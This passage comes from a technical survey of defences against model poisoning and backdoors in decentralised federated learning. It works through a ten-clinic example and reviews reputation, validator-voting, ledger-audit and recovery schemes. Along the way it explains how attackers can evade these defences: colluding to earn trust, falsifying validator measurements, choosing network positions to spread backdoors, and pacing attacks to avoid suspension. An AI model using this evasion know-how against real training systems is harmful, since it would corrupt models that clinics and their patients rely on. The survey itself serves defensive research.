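Each pixel has a value between 0 and 1. The functions differ only on very bright images, and everywhere else both have an output and a gradient of zero. A search that starts outside the bright region therefore has no direction to follow. For 1,024 independent, uniformly random pixels, the chance of starting inside it is less than 10⁻⁵⁵. (The published proof uses 1/2 instead of 3/4, but about half of all random images exceed that value, so the region would not be tiny.)

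This example shows that a backdoor can exist where a gradient search won't find it. ARGUS can still work, because it starts its search from real images and normally gets useful gradients from trained networks.

Wang and colleagues also proved that if small changes to inputs can fool a network, then a small change to one layer can plant a backdoor for those inputs. The proof requires the layer's activations for all the examples to be linearly independent. This is impossible if there are more examples than the layer has inputs, as there usually are in a full training set. Where the condition does hold, the size of the change is at most

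ε × √m / ρ

Here ε limits the size of the input changes, m is the number of backdoored examples, and ρ is the smallest singular value of the activations, which is close to zero when some activations are nearly redundant. When this limit is low, a backdoor may barely change the size of an update, so a norm check would miss it.

Attackers face limits too, because a backdoor is useful only if its trigger works reliably. Moving the trigger every round made the backdoor harder for ARGUS to detect, but also much less effective. Rieger and colleagues found a similar trade-off when attackers trained their models to resemble honest ones. When the resemblance was too close, the backdoor became so weak that averaging with honest models removed it.

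## Combining judgements across neighbours and rounds

Every detector sometimes flags honest participants, so a network that expelled anyone after a single flag would gradually lose most of its members. Suppose a network has 50 participants, 5 of them malicious, and uses a detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. On average, the detector flags 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 malicious participants and 45 × 0.05 = 2.25 honest ones per round.

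If the errors are independent, an honest participant has a 0.95²⁰ chance, or about 36 per cent, of getting through 20 rounds without a flag. Excluding anyone with one flag would remove about 29 of the 45 honest participants. Requiring more flags helps a great deal:

| Flags required | Honest participants removed in 20 rounds | Average number of rounds before an attacker has this many flags |
|---|---|---|
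| 1 | 28.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.6 |

Waiting for the fifth flag does little harm if nodes also leave each flagged model out of that round's merge, because an attacker would get only about 0.6 models past the detector, on average, before its fifth flag.

But the count needs a time limit. Over 200 rounds, the five-flag rule would remove about 44 of the 45 honest participants, because each would collect about ten flags. Counting only the flags from the last 20 rounds or so largely avoids this, but it helps an attacker that pauses between attacks. One that attacks every fifth round would average 4.4 flags in 20 rounds and more often than not stay below five.

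### The same mistake every round

Skewed data break the assumption that errors are independent. Clinic 9, the specialist lung centre, has unusual data in every round, so a detector that flags it once will probably flag it again.

Suppose the detector flags the same two honest participants in every round and a third in every fourth round. The average is still 2.25 false flags per round, but after 20 rounds the five-flag rule removes all three. Requiring more flags for removal wouldn't protect the first two, because they have 20 flags each, while an attacker has 18 on average.

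VBFL, a system that excludes participants after repeated flags, seems to make this mistake often. *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* (Chen, Asif and colleagues, 2021) describes the system. In each round, some devices train the shared model, others vote as validators on the results, and the rest record the votes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. A device gets a flag if more validators vote against its model than for it, and six flags in a row put it on a blacklist.

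Each validator trains the merged model on its own data for one pass and uses the result as a reference. It votes against any model whose accuracy is more than 8 percentage points lower than the reference's. Validators originally compared each new model's accuracy with that of the previous merged model, but this didn't work because honest models also became much less accurate as soon as a device trained them on its own data.

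With 3 of 20 devices adding noise to their models, VBFL reached 87 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with about 12 per cent without a defence. However, the data was evenly distributed across devices, and every validator had the full test set. Chen and colleagues also chose the 8-point threshold by examining results from devices they knew to be malicious, but real validators wouldn't know which devices were malicious.

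*PoCQ* later tested VBFL on skewed data, with a more permissive threshold because the original one rejected nearly every honest update. Across five runs, one per attack, VBFL rejected 7.7 per cent of honest updates on average and excluded 25 of 80 honest nodes. Assuming the test kept the six-flag rule, the errors must have fallen repeatedly on the same nodes. If they had been independent, the chance of six in a row excluding even one honest node across all five runs would have been below one in a thousand.

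### Reputation scores

A reputation score replaces the count of flags with a running average. In RepuNet, Marroqui Penalva and colleagues have each node give every neighbour a score between 0 and 1 on four measures:

- **Model similarity:** how closely the neighbour's model matches the node's own.
- **Parameters changed:** whether an unusually large share of the model's parameters has changed, compared with the neighbour's past.
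- **Arrival time:** whether the model arrives much later than usual. A delay of up to 50 per cent above the average carries no penalty.
- **Message volume:** whether the neighbour sends many more messages than nodes sent in the previous round.

The node gives the most weight to whichever measures have moved furthest from the neighbour's past values. In one experiment, a neighbour began sending poisoned models in round 7, and its scores were:

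| Measure | Round 6 | Round 7 | Weight in round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model similarity | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Parameters changed | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Arrival time | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Message volume | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The weighted score for round 7 is 0.48. With equal weights it would be 0.62, which is just above the 0.6 that RepuNet typically requires before it merges a neighbour's model.

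RepuNet then averages the new score with the neighbour's earlier reputation. If the new score counted for half, a reputation of 0.85 would fall to 0.67 in round 7 and to 0.55 in round 8. The node would therefore merge one poisoned model, with a reduced weight, before excluding the neighbour. An excluded neighbour can keep sending models and regain its reputation by behaving normally.

Comparing each neighbour with its own past probably helps clinic 9, whose model is unusual in much the same way every round. It would also help clinic 3 escape notice, as FLDetector would.

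Marroqui Penalva and colleagues tested RepuNet on networks of up to 25 nodes with skewed data. Their abstract reports F1 scores above 95 per cent on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and about 76 per cent on CIFAR-10. These scores measure how well the trained models classify images, not how many attackers RepuNet found or how many honest nodes it excluded.

The detailed results for model poisoning are also much lower than the abstract suggests, with F1 scores between 41 and 69 per cent. When three of ten nodes were attackers, the score was 68 per cent with RepuNet (in round 8) and 36 per cent without it (in round 11), so the two figures are not strictly comparable. RepuNet made almost no difference when attackers poisoned their models only every second or third round, although those attacks seem to have done little harm anyway.

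The evidence on message traffic is clearer. When attackers flooded the network from round 7, their reputations fell from about 0.98 to between 0.38 and 0.48, while honest nodes stayed around 0.80. Attackers that paused between floods regained some reputation, and Marroqui Penalva and colleagues suggest the system may need a longer memory.

### False accusations

A node can also ask other nodes about a neighbour, which helps if it has seen too little of that neighbour to judge. RepuNet combines the two as follows:

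final reputation = η × own score + (1 − η) × average of the other nodes' scores

where η (eta) sets how much the node relies on its own judgement. RepuNet assumes that any node running its reputation software reports honestly, but clinic 7 could run the software and still send false scores.

Suppose clinic 5 gives clinic 6 a score of 0.75 and sets η to 0.5. Clinics 4 and 7 also receive clinic 6's models. Clinic 4 reports 0.75, but clinic 7 falsely reports 0. Their average is 0.375, so clinic 6's final reputation is 0.56 and clinic 5 rejects an honest neighbour. The median of all three scores would have been 0.75, but the median would also fail if a second report were false.

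Majority votes have the same weakness. Suppose a network has 20 nodes, and five randomly chosen validators vote on each update. If four nodes are malicious, an honest node's update will face a malicious majority about 4 per cent of the time. Over 20 rounds, the node has a 53 per cent chance of at least one false rejection. If nine nodes are malicious, the update will face a malicious majority 44 per cent of the time.

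ARGUS makes accusations harder to invent, because another neighbour has to recover a similar trigger.

### Attackers that agree with one another

Colluding attackers can earn good reputations by sending similar models. Bouhaddi and Adi (2025), in *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, show how this defeats a defence that relies on agreement. Each node takes the median of its neighbours' models, measures how far each neighbour is from it, and calculates

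trust score = exp(−distance / standard deviation of the distances)

The neighbour's new reputation is 70 per cent its old reputation and 30 per cent this score. Suppose three of a node's four neighbours collude and send identical models. The median is then their model, so each colluder has a distance of zero and a trust score of 1. The honest neighbour's score is about 0.1, however far away its model is. The scores would be the same if the three identical models were honest and the fourth malicious.

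To detect such coalitions, a node also looks at its own loss. It raises an alarm when three conditions hold together:

1. The neighbours' updates agree unusually closely.
2. More than 60 per cent of the neighbours have a reputation of at least 0.8.
3. The node's own loss is still above 0.5.

After an alarm, the node gives its own model 95 per cent of the weight in each merge for ten rounds. If its loss has fallen by then, it gradually readmits the neighbours. Otherwise, it continues to rely mainly on its own data.

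Bouhaddi and Adi simulated 50 nodes, each with four neighbours on average, using skewed handwritten-digit data. Trust scores alone detected over 65 per cent of malicious neighbours when there was one attacker, 42 per cent when 40 per cent of the neighbours colluded, and 18 per cent when all of them did. The full defence detected more than 90 per cent in every case.

They don't give a false-positive rate, which matters because honest neighbours can also meet all three conditions. Clinic 3, whose scrambled labels keep its loss high, could easily mistake its honest neighbours for a coalition. Like other checks on loss, the alarm could also miss a backdoor.

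### Publishing the evidence for a vote

PoCQ takes a different approach to dishonest votes by making validators publish the numbers behind them. All participants start each round from the same shared model, and the round then works like this:

1. Each participant trains the model and publishes a signed hash of its update, together with the norm of each layer's changes.
2. Once everyone has published, the participant sends the update itself to between four and six validators. The previous block of the ledger determines who they are, so nobody can choose their own judges.
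3. Each validator compares the update with the others it holds, including its own.
4. It publishes its vote and the measurements behind it.
5. The network accepts the update if more than half the votes are in favour, giving more weight to validators with higher reputations.

Publishing the hashes first stops an attacker from waiting to see the honest updates and then designing its own to resemble them. It also exposes a participant that submits an exact copy of another's update, because the same hash appears twice.

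In step 3, the validator divides each layer's norm by the median for that layer among the other updates it holds. In the experiments, it rejected an update if at least two of the four layers had ratios above 2.5 or below 0.1. Suppose the median norms are 2, 3, 10 and 1, and a new update has norms of 6, 4, 30 and 1.2. The ratios are 3.0, 1.3, 3.0 and 1.2, so the validator votes against the update. Requiring two unusual layers protects honest participants whose skewed data affect only one layer.

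The validator also rejects an update whose cosine similarity with the median direction is below −0.1. This catches reversed updates, whose norms are normal.

### Which votes others can recompute

Anyone can check the size test, because the norms and the lists of validators are public. The direction test requires the updates themselves, which only a few validators hold. A participant can challenge a vote if it believes the validator rejected its update unfairly. The validator must then reveal the updates it used, and other nodes can recalculate the cosine. A participant whose challenge fails loses some reputation, to discourage frivolous challenges.

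Only the participant whose update was rejected can make a challenge. A validator colluding with an attacker could therefore approve a reversed update by publishing a false cosine. The update's norms would look normal, and nobody would have the right to demand the evidence. The attacker would still need to collude with enough of its validators to win the vote.

In tests with three, six and nine dishonest validators among 20 nodes, PoCQ removed all of them and no honest nodes. These validators voted against every update even when their own published measurements supported it, so they were easy to catch. A validator that also falsified the cosine would look consistent until someone challenged it.

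### Removal and suspension

PoCQ removes a participant permanently only if the ledger proves misconduct, such as a copied update, an update that doesn't match its hash, or a vote that contradicts the validator's own measurements. An unusual update could come from an honest participant with skewed data, so it only lowers the sender's reputation:

new reputation = 0.9 × old reputation ± 0.1

The sign is positive if the network accepts the update and negative if it rejects it. Reputations start at 0.5, and a participant whose reputation falls below 0.1 is suspended for five rounds. The suspension doubles with each repeat.

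Three rejections in a row reduce a reputation from the starting value to 0.35, 0.22 and then 0.09, which leads to a suspension. A participant with a perfect reputation of 1 is suspended after six rejections in a row. A participant can avoid suspension indefinitely if the network rejects its updates only every third round, because its reputation never settles below about 0.26. The network would still leave out the rejected updates.

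Suspensions limit the harm from false alarms, but clinic 9 could still be excluded much of the time. After suspensions of 5, 10 and 20 rounds, a fourth would last 40 rounds.

### How well PoCQ works

*PoCQ* compares the system with VBFL and LBFL. In LBFL, a committee scores participants partly on how much data they have and how long they trained, both of which they report themselves. The experiments used 20 nodes, four of them malicious, on images of colon tissue. The average precision over five attacks was:

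| What the system excluded | PoCQ | Better of VBFL and LBFL | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates, skewed data | 0.581 | 0.391 | 49% |
| Updates, unskewed data | 0.878 | 0.287 | 206% |
| Nodes, skewed data | 0.667 | 0.324 | 106% |

The 206 per cent gain is large partly because the other systems did so badly. With skewed data, PoCQ's precision for updates is well above theirs but still only 0.581.

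For nodes, PoCQ's higher precision came with lower recall. Across the five skewed runs, there were 20 malicious and 80 honest nodes in total:

| System | Malicious nodes excluded | Honest nodes excluded |
|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | 8 of 20 | 4 of 80 |
| VBFL | 12 of 20 | 25 of 80 |
| LBFL | 12 of 20 | 42 of 80 |

PoCQ's results depended heavily on the attack. With skewed data, it excluded 93 per cent of updates with added noise and 91 per cent of reversed ones, but no more than 8 per cent of those from the three attacks designed to look normal. Updates from one of these attacks, LIE, had an average cosine of 0.69 with the median direction, compared with 0.23 for honest updates. Since LIE's updates were closer to the median direction than honest ones, a stricter cosine threshold would have made the filtering worse.

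With only four attackers, the missed attacks did little damage. Even without any defence, the three subtler attacks lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points. More attackers could do much more harm. PoCQ still worked with eight nodes that reversed their updates, but with ten it rejected 96 per cent of honest updates and accuracy fell to 13.2 per cent. With ten, attackers often made up the majority of a validator's comparison group, so the median pointed in the direction of their updates.

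Removing some attackers can also make the others more influential. In one test, six nodes cast dishonest votes and another four sent subtly poisoned updates. PoCQ removed the six dishonest voters but also suspended four honest nodes, leaving four attackers among the ten active nodes. Accuracy fell from 77.6 per cent in the clean run to 67.7 per cent.

Participants that copy another participant's update can avoid detection by changing it slightly. PoCQ caught every exact copy, but none of the four nodes that altered a neighbour's update before sending it. Accuracy hardly changed, because the altered copies were still close to honest updates.

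The whole protocol added about 8 per cent to the length of each round, compared with 45 per cent for VBFL. That comparison may be unfair, because *PoCQ* describes VBFL's validators as retraining every model they receive, whereas in Chen and colleagues' algorithm, each validator trains only one reference model per round.

The ten clinics couldn't use PoCQ or VBFL unchanged, because both systems need all participants to start each round from the same model.

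### Trust scores on a ledger

A ledger protects a score from later changes, but the score is only as good as the method behind it. In Justine, Manamohan and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmShield*, participants elect a leader each round, using past trust scores from the ledger. The leader collects selected layers from all participants, groups similar ones and measures how far each is from the centre of the main group. It then calculates

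new trust = (1 − α) × old trust + α × (1 − distance / largest distance)

where α sets how quickly trust changes. There is also a penalty if a participant's parameters don't match the hash it published. The most distant participant always gets zero for the current round, even if everyone is honest. The protocol doesn't have other participants recalculate the leader's scores, so a dishonest leader could favour its accomplices.

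SwarmShield's results are hard to interpret. In the main tests, one of three participants was malicious. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy under attack was about 71 per cent with SwarmShield and 57 to 59 per cent without it. But accuracy was also about 58 per cent when nobody attacked, with or without SwarmShield. Stopping an attack shouldn't make a model 13 points more accurate than one that was never attacked, so the runs probably differed in some other way.

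In one test on heart recordings with two classes, where the malicious participant flipped labels, accuracy was 41 per cent without the SwarmShield defence and 2 per cent with it. The defended model therefore chose the wrong class almost every time, as it would if the trust scores had favoured the malicious participant. Justine and colleagues explain that updates trained on flipped labels looked statistically similar to honest ones.

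### Auditing past updates

Checking participants' histories in every round could slow training down. Al Mallah and López, in *Blockchain-based Monitoring for Poison Attack Detection in Decentralized Federated Learning*, assign this job to separate nodes, called monitors. The monitors examine past updates and supply a list of participants they classify as reliable, while other nodes select participants and merge their new updates.

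Participants keep their old updates but can't change them without detection. Each participant hashes every update, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes them again until one remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final hash, its root, goes on the ledger with the participant's signature. To check an update, a monitor needs the update and the hashes that link it to the root, of which there are ten for a tree of 1,024 updates.

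The monitors choose a random period to examine, so participants have to keep a complete record. The ledger stores only 32 bytes for each root, but a participant with a 45-megabyte model would have to store 9 gigabytes of updates after 200 rounds. It would also have to show the monitors the updates they ask for, which could reveal information about its data.

Al Mallah and López tested monitoring with three, six and nine participants. Adding participants increased the monitors' workload but didn't noticeably delay the nodes that merged updates, because monitoring and merging run in parallel. In another test, one of ten participants started sending random parameters after round 30, and training converged only with monitoring. The study shows the delays only as graphs and doesn't measure how often monitoring excludes honest participants.

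The network has no protection until the monitors have collected enough history to judge anyone. Random audits can also miss a short attack. If a monitor examines five consecutive rounds from the last 20, it has a 31 per cent chance of including any particular round near the middle. Even if it finds a poisoned update there, about ten rounds of training have already built on it.

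## Responding to an attack in progress

A clinic that suspects a neighbour doesn't have to exclude it. Merging already dilutes each model's influence, and with some kinds of bad data, excluding participants does more harm than leaving them in.

### What averaging absorbs

*The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data* measures what happens when nobody is excluded. Fifty nodes learned to recognise handwritten digits in a network with a few hubs, where most nodes had few links. In the worst case, the researchers altered 90 per cent of the nines to look like fours but kept the label "nine". They gave the altered images either to the best-connected node alone or to the 45 best-connected nodes. The F1 scores were:

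| Altered images | Fours | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| All at the main hub | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Spread over 45 nodes | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The study credits averaging, which is supposed to stop any one node from dominating. But the merge gave more weight to larger datasets, and the hub held about six times as many images as any other node. A node linked only to the hub would have taken about 85 per cent of its merged model from the hub. The number of nodes with real nines probably mattered more. When the hub held all the altered images, the other 49 nodes each had about a dozen real nines, whereas only five nodes had any when the altered images were spread out.

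Averaging can outperform rules that filter out unusual models. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies participants that have wrong labels but otherwise follow the protocol. When data are strongly skewed, the worst-case error of weighted averaging grows with the square of the share of poisoned participants in the whole network. For a common class of robust merging rules, which includes trimmed mean, it grows at least with the square of the largest poisoned share in any honest node's merge. If clinics 3 and 7 had only wrong labels, the poisoned share would be 2 in 10 for the network and 2 in 5 for clinic 5's merge. The worst-case error of the robust rules would then be at least four times that of averaging, apart from constants that the proof leaves open.

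Averaging can also do better than robust rules when honest participants are connected only through poisoned ones, or when honest participants have few links to each other and some have many poisoned neighbours. A poisoned participant still merges honest models and passes them on, so filtering it out also removes a route between honest participants. All three cases require strongly skewed data. In experiments with ten participants, one of which flipped its labels, robust rules did as well as averaging or better on unskewed data, but averaging was best or among the best when each participant held different classes.

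Neither study covers model poisoning or backdoors. The proof assumes that wrong labels can pull a participant's gradient only a limited distance from the overall gradient, but an attacker that edits its model can move its gradient any distance. Honest nodes' real fours and nines help correct the damage from mislabelled ones, but honest data do nothing to correct a backdoor triggered by a white square on an X-ray, because no honest clinic has X-rays with that square.

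The attackers' position in the network also strongly affects backdoor attacks. In *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) placed five backdoor attackers in a 50-node network with hubs. The average attack success rate at honest nodes was 19.7 per cent with random placement and 49.6 per cent when the attackers were the best-connected nodes.

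### From clipping to ejection

A node has several possible responses, listed here from mildest to most severe:

| Response | Evidence needed | How to reverse it | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the size of a model's contribution | None, if it applies to everyone | Raise the limit | Unusual honest models have less effect |
| Reduce a neighbour's weight | Somewhat poor test results | Restore the weight as results improve | The node learns less from an honest neighbour |
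| Reject one model | One clear failure, such as a confirmed trigger | Test the next model afresh | One round of the neighbour's training |
| Suspend the neighbour | Several failures close together | End the suspension after a set time or after passed tests | Several rounds of training |
| Eject it | Proof of misconduct, or further failures during a trial period | Readmit it after people have investigated | All its future training |
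| Change the network's links | Grounds for suspension, and a better neighbour available | Restore the old link | Lost training, and perhaps a worse neighbour |

Clipping shrinks any contribution that exceeds a limit:

clipped contribution = contribution × min(1, limit / size of contribution)

In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) set one limit on neighbours' updates and another on a node's own, so that the node's own training can count for more. They report that this prevents backdoors without reducing accuracy.

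The clinics exchange whole models, so clinic 5 would clip the difference between each neighbour's model and its own. If the limit is 5 and each neighbour has a weight of a fifth, one bad neighbour can move the merged model by at most 1 per round, and two by at most 2. Clipping does not change a reversed or backdoored model that is within the limit. The limit has to allow for the ordinary distance between honest clinics' models, which is larger in a sparse network.

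When a node rejects a model, it has to reassign that model's weight. Suppose clinics 3 and 7 both send bad models, but clinic 5 rejects only clinic 7's. If clinic 5 divides the freed weight equally among the remaining models, clinic 3's share rises from 20 to 25 per cent. Clinic 5 can avoid increasing clinic 3's influence by adding the freed weight to its own model, although it then learns less from its honest neighbours.

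How sure a node should be before it excludes a participant depends on how much harm would come from excluding an honest one or keeping a malicious one. In *Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack*, Kianpisheh, Taleb and colleagues (2025) use network traffic to predict the probability that an attacker will take over each device, and exclude devices for which it is high. They point out that excluding a device at a probability of 40 to 60 per cent may reduce accuracy, because the device may be honest.

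If merging a bad model does four times as much harm as rejecting an honest one, rejection is worthwhile when 4p is greater than 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model is bad. This means p must be above 20 per cent. For clinic 9, the lung centre, rejecting an honest model might do more harm than merging a bad one. If it does four times as much, p must be above 80 per cent.

Longer exclusions need stronger evidence, because they do more harm if the participant is honest and because one wrongful exclusion can lead to others, as happened when AntiFLipper used raw accuracy reports. PoCQ therefore starts with short suspensions, RepuNet lets excluded neighbours regain their reputation, and ARGUS ejects a neighbour only if it fails again soon after two rejections in a row. To readmit participants based on their behaviour, a node has to keep receiving and testing models that it doesn't use.

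### Checking for an attack before removing anyone

Strong defences can do harm when there is no attack, as Sentinel did on skewed data. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, calculate the cost for merging rules that can withstand a chosen number of bad participants. If a rule guards against g bad models out of n and b are actually bad, where g is at least b, then

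worst-case squared error ≥ g / (n − b − g) × spread of the honest models

The spread is the average squared distance of the honest models from their mean. Clinic 5 merges five models, including its own. If none is bad, the factor is 0.25 when the clinic guards against one bad model and 0.67 when it guards against two. If two are bad, guarding against two gives a factor of 2, while guarding against only one can allow unlimited error. Skewed data increase the spread, so unnecessary protection adds more error.

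A conditionally activated defence tries to avoid this cost by removing participants only when there are signs of an attack. Han, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, describe one for systems with a server:

1. The server compares each participant's model with the last shared model and with the same participant's previous model, using cosine similarity.
2. If every similarity is above a threshold, it merges all the models as usual.
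3. If any similarity is below the threshold, it measures how far each model is from the last shared model.
4. It removes the models whose distance is more than a set number of standard deviations above the average.

When four of the ten participants were attackers and the similarity threshold was 0.5, the first check was at least 93 per cent accurate in detecting whether an attack was under way.

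The removal step is much less precise. Han and colleagues base it on the "3σ rule", but with ten participants no value can be more than 2.85 standard deviations above the average, so a limit of three would never remove anyone. A limit of 0.5 worked best in their tests. If honest participants' distances follow a normal distribution, that limit removes about 31 per cent of them whenever the first check gives a false alarm, so the first check has to be very reliable.

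The attacks were also fairly easy to notice. They included random parameters, parameters set to zero, and whole models designed to replace the shared one. A backdoor like clinic 7's might change the similarity too little to trigger the second stage. An attacker could also change its model gradually, since each accepted model becomes the reference for the next.

Without a server, clinic 5 could run both stages itself, comparing its neighbours' models with its own last merged model. It wouldn't need the zero-knowledge proofs that Han and colleagues use to let participants verify the server's work. But five models are too few for the removal step, as they were for CrowdGuard.

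### Changing the links

Ejecting participants can leave a network poorly connected. If the honest clinics eject clinics 3 and 7, only the links from 4 to 2 and from 6 to 8 connect clinics 4, 5 and 6 to the other five honest clinics. Losing both links would split the network. Adding new links could improve the connection, and changing links can also be a defence in itself.

*Leveraging MTD to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Decentralized FL with Non-IID Data* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2024) uses moving target defence (MTD), which means changing a system so that an attacker can't rely on its layout. Each node scores other nodes' models by their similarity to its own and by their loss on its validation data. It then uses the clustering algorithm DBSCAN to look for separate groups of scores. Unlike k-means, DBSCAN can find just one group. If it finds several, the node treats this as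 an alarm and sets its thresholds between the groups. The node then drops neighbours that fail the thresholds and links to other nodes that pass.

In reactive mode, a node changes its links only after an alarm. In proactive mode, it reviews them every round, and if there is only one group, it uses its own model's loss as the threshold. If it then has too few neighbours, it adds the nodes with the most similar models, even if they failed the test. Nodes can also switch at random between rules for merging models.

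Feng and colleagues tested ten nodes with skewed data. When 70 per cent of the nodes flipped their labels in a fully connected network, F1 scores fell below 0.2 under all four merging rules (plain averaging, Krum, median and trimmed mean). When the links between nodes changed, scores stayed above 0.9 on handwritten digits and 0.7 on CIFAR-10. Switching merging rules without changing the links worked no better than keeping one rule.

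The CIFAR-10 result is surprisingly good, given that plain averaging scored only 0.58 without an attack. Feng and colleagues think that linking similar nodes reduces the harm from skewed data. In a larger test with 20 nodes, 30 per cent of them attackers, the score was only about 0.5. The benefit may therefore depend on the size of the network.

The method was much weaker against backdoors. Honest and malicious nodes had similar scores, so the scores couldn't be used to choose which links to drop. Attackers might even gain links, because a backdoored model with low loss and high similarity makes its node look like a good neighbour.

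Changing links also has drawbacks that these tests hardly cover. Feng and colleagues write that the method needs no extra messages, but a node can't score a model it hasn't received. In a ring, it would need models from nodes beyond its neighbours. Clinics might also need new data-protection agreements before they could exchange models. If every clinic prefers similar neighbours, clinic 9 may end up with none.

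### When trust should fade

The defence of Vaishnav and colleagues makes new links conditional on trust. Each device checks whether a neighbour's list of its own links includes the device itself, and counts how often the list is right or wrong. It multiplies both counts by 0.9 each round, so old evidence fades:

trust = right reports / (right reports + wrong reports)

A neighbour whose trust is below 0.25 gets no weight in the merge. If a neighbour with a long honest record starts lying every round, its trust after k lies is 0.9ᵏ, which falls below the limit after 14 rounds. If a long-term liar starts reporting honestly, its trust passes the limit after three rounds. These figures are based on one report per round and leave out the other evidence the method can use, but they show that a low limit can make trust slow to lose and quick to regain. Separate checks on the models might catch the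 attacker sooner.

If a device rejects all its neighbours, it trains alone. When 80 per cent of devices were attackers, devices reached 90.8 per cent accuracy on the first dataset, close to the 92.7 per cent they reached by training alone. With 70 per cent attackers, they reached only 86.2 per cent, although attackers had no weight in any merge. The lower accuracy may have come from merging with a few honest devices whose data were too different. A device could guard against this by testing both models and keeping its own if the merged one is much worse.

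Participants still need to exclude attackers even if they take smaller training steps during an attack. In Vaishnav and colleagues' analysis, the harm from a bad model that gets into the merge doesn't shrink with the step size, so when steps are very small, honest participants' training is too weak to counter it.

### Where the attackers sit

Attackers can choose which participants to take over. Gabrielli and Tolomei measure how much a set of attackers can influence honest nodes over T merges:

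exposure = (1 / number of honest nodes) × Σₜ Σᵢ Σₖ (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ

Here t runs from 1 to T, i over the honest nodes and k over the attackers. (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ is the share of node k's model that reaches node i after t merges. In the ten-clinic network, attackers at clinics 7 and 8 would have three honest neighbours each, so the exposure in the first merge would be 6 × 0.2 / 8 = 0.15. Attackers at clinics 3 and 7 would have four each, so the exposure would be 8 × 0.2 / 8 = 0.20. The second figure is higher because attackers that sit apart have less influence on each other and more on honest nodes.

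Choosing positions by this measure made backdoors much more successful in some of the 50-node networks:

| Network | Random positions | Positions chosen by exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 19.7% | 59.5% |
| Dense core with a sparse edge | 17.0% | 60.6% |
| Ring of small, fully linked groups | 38.6% | 44.0% |

Tests that place attackers at random, as UBAR's did, can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is. Gabrielli and Tolomei report that well-chosen positions also helped attackers when nodes used robust merging. An attacker may not need to see the whole network to choose good positions. Syros and colleagues found that seeing about 20 per cent of the nodes was enough to plant a backdoor.

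Defenders can use the same calculation to decide which participants to test most carefully. Changing the links during training should also reduce the advantage an attacker gains by choosing its position, but Gabrielli and Tolomei assume fixed links, and Feng and colleagues didn't test attackers that choose their positions.

### Damage that remains after exclusion

Excluding an attacker stops new damage but leaves what honest nodes have already merged. Suppose clinic 7 sends the same bad model every round and never merges anyone else's. If we ignore training, its model makes up the following share of the average honest clinic's model:

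| Merges before exclusion | Share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 53% |

If the neighbours then exclude clinic 7 and add its weight to their own models, further merging spreads the damage more evenly but doesn't reduce the average damage. Only training can reduce it, and that may be slow, as it was for the backdoor in ARGUS's tests.

A clinic can instead return to a model that it saved before the attack. Saving its own models takes little space, but it is hard to know which ones are clean. If the loss rose, the cumulative-sum alarm gives an estimate of when the attack began. For a backdoor, the clinic could add the trigger that ARGUS recovered to some validation X-rays and run them through its saved models, from newest to oldest, until the trigger stops working. Returning to an earlier model would lose all the honest training done since it was saved. Retraining from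 the beginning without the attacker is the surest remedy but takes the most computation.

*FedRecover* (2022) reduces the cost of retraining in systems with a server. The server stores the shared models and all participants' updates during normal training. Once it has identified the attackers, it replays the training without them and estimates most of the honest updates instead of asking participants to compute them again:

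estimated update = stored update + H × (recovered model − original model)

H estimates the curvature of the loss, as in FLDetector. The correction is necessary because honest participants originally trained from a poisoned model, so their stored updates differ slightly from what they would have sent in a clean run. Participants still compute some exact updates to stop errors from building up. The server would have to store about 90 gigabytes of updates for ten clinics, 200 rounds and a 45-megabyte model. *FedRecover* leaves open how well the method works against attackers who plan for detection and recovery from the start.

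Removing a participant's past influence is a form of machine unlearning. A simpler version subtracts the participant's own updates from the final model, but the participant's indirect influence remains because honest participants trained from models that already contained those updates.

### Why recovery is harder without a server

A central server can restore one saved model and send it to everyone. In a decentralised network, each node has its own model history, and a node that restores an earlier model alone soon picks up the damage again from its neighbours. After five merges in the example above, clinic 7's model makes up 44 per cent of clinic 5's. If clinic 5 returns to a clean model and excludes clinic 7, that share falls to zero. But its other neighbours still have damaged models, so the next merge raises the share to 19 per cent.

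The honest clinics therefore need to go back together. They have to agree on which participant to exclude and how far back to go, and each needs a saved model from before the damage reached it. In gossip learning, where nodes have no common rounds, even choosing a common point in time is difficult. If one accusation were enough to make everyone go back, a malicious participant such as clinic 7 could also stop the network's progress by repeatedly making false accusations. Requiring several confirmations, as ARGUS can, would make this harder.

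*FedRecover*'s method has the same problem. Clinic 5 could store the models it received from clinics 4 and 6, but to work out what those clinics would have sent in a clean run, it would also need to correct the models they had received from their own neighbours, which in turn depend on other clinics. All the honest clinics would therefore have to replay the training together, exchanging corrected models after each merge. If they can organise that, retraining from a common clean starting point may be simpler.

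### Repairing clinic 3

Excluding clinic 3, whose export software scrambled the labels, would protect its neighbours but lose good X-rays. It would also leave the fault unfixed, and clinic 3 might keep using a badly trained model for its own patients.

A better response is to suspend clinic 3's contributions, tell it why, and keep sending it models. Its staff can use those models to run a loss-based data check, which should lead them to the fault. The original records still hold the right diagnoses, so once the staff have fixed the software, they can export the whole dataset again without relabelling each X-ray by hand. They should also replace the validation labels.

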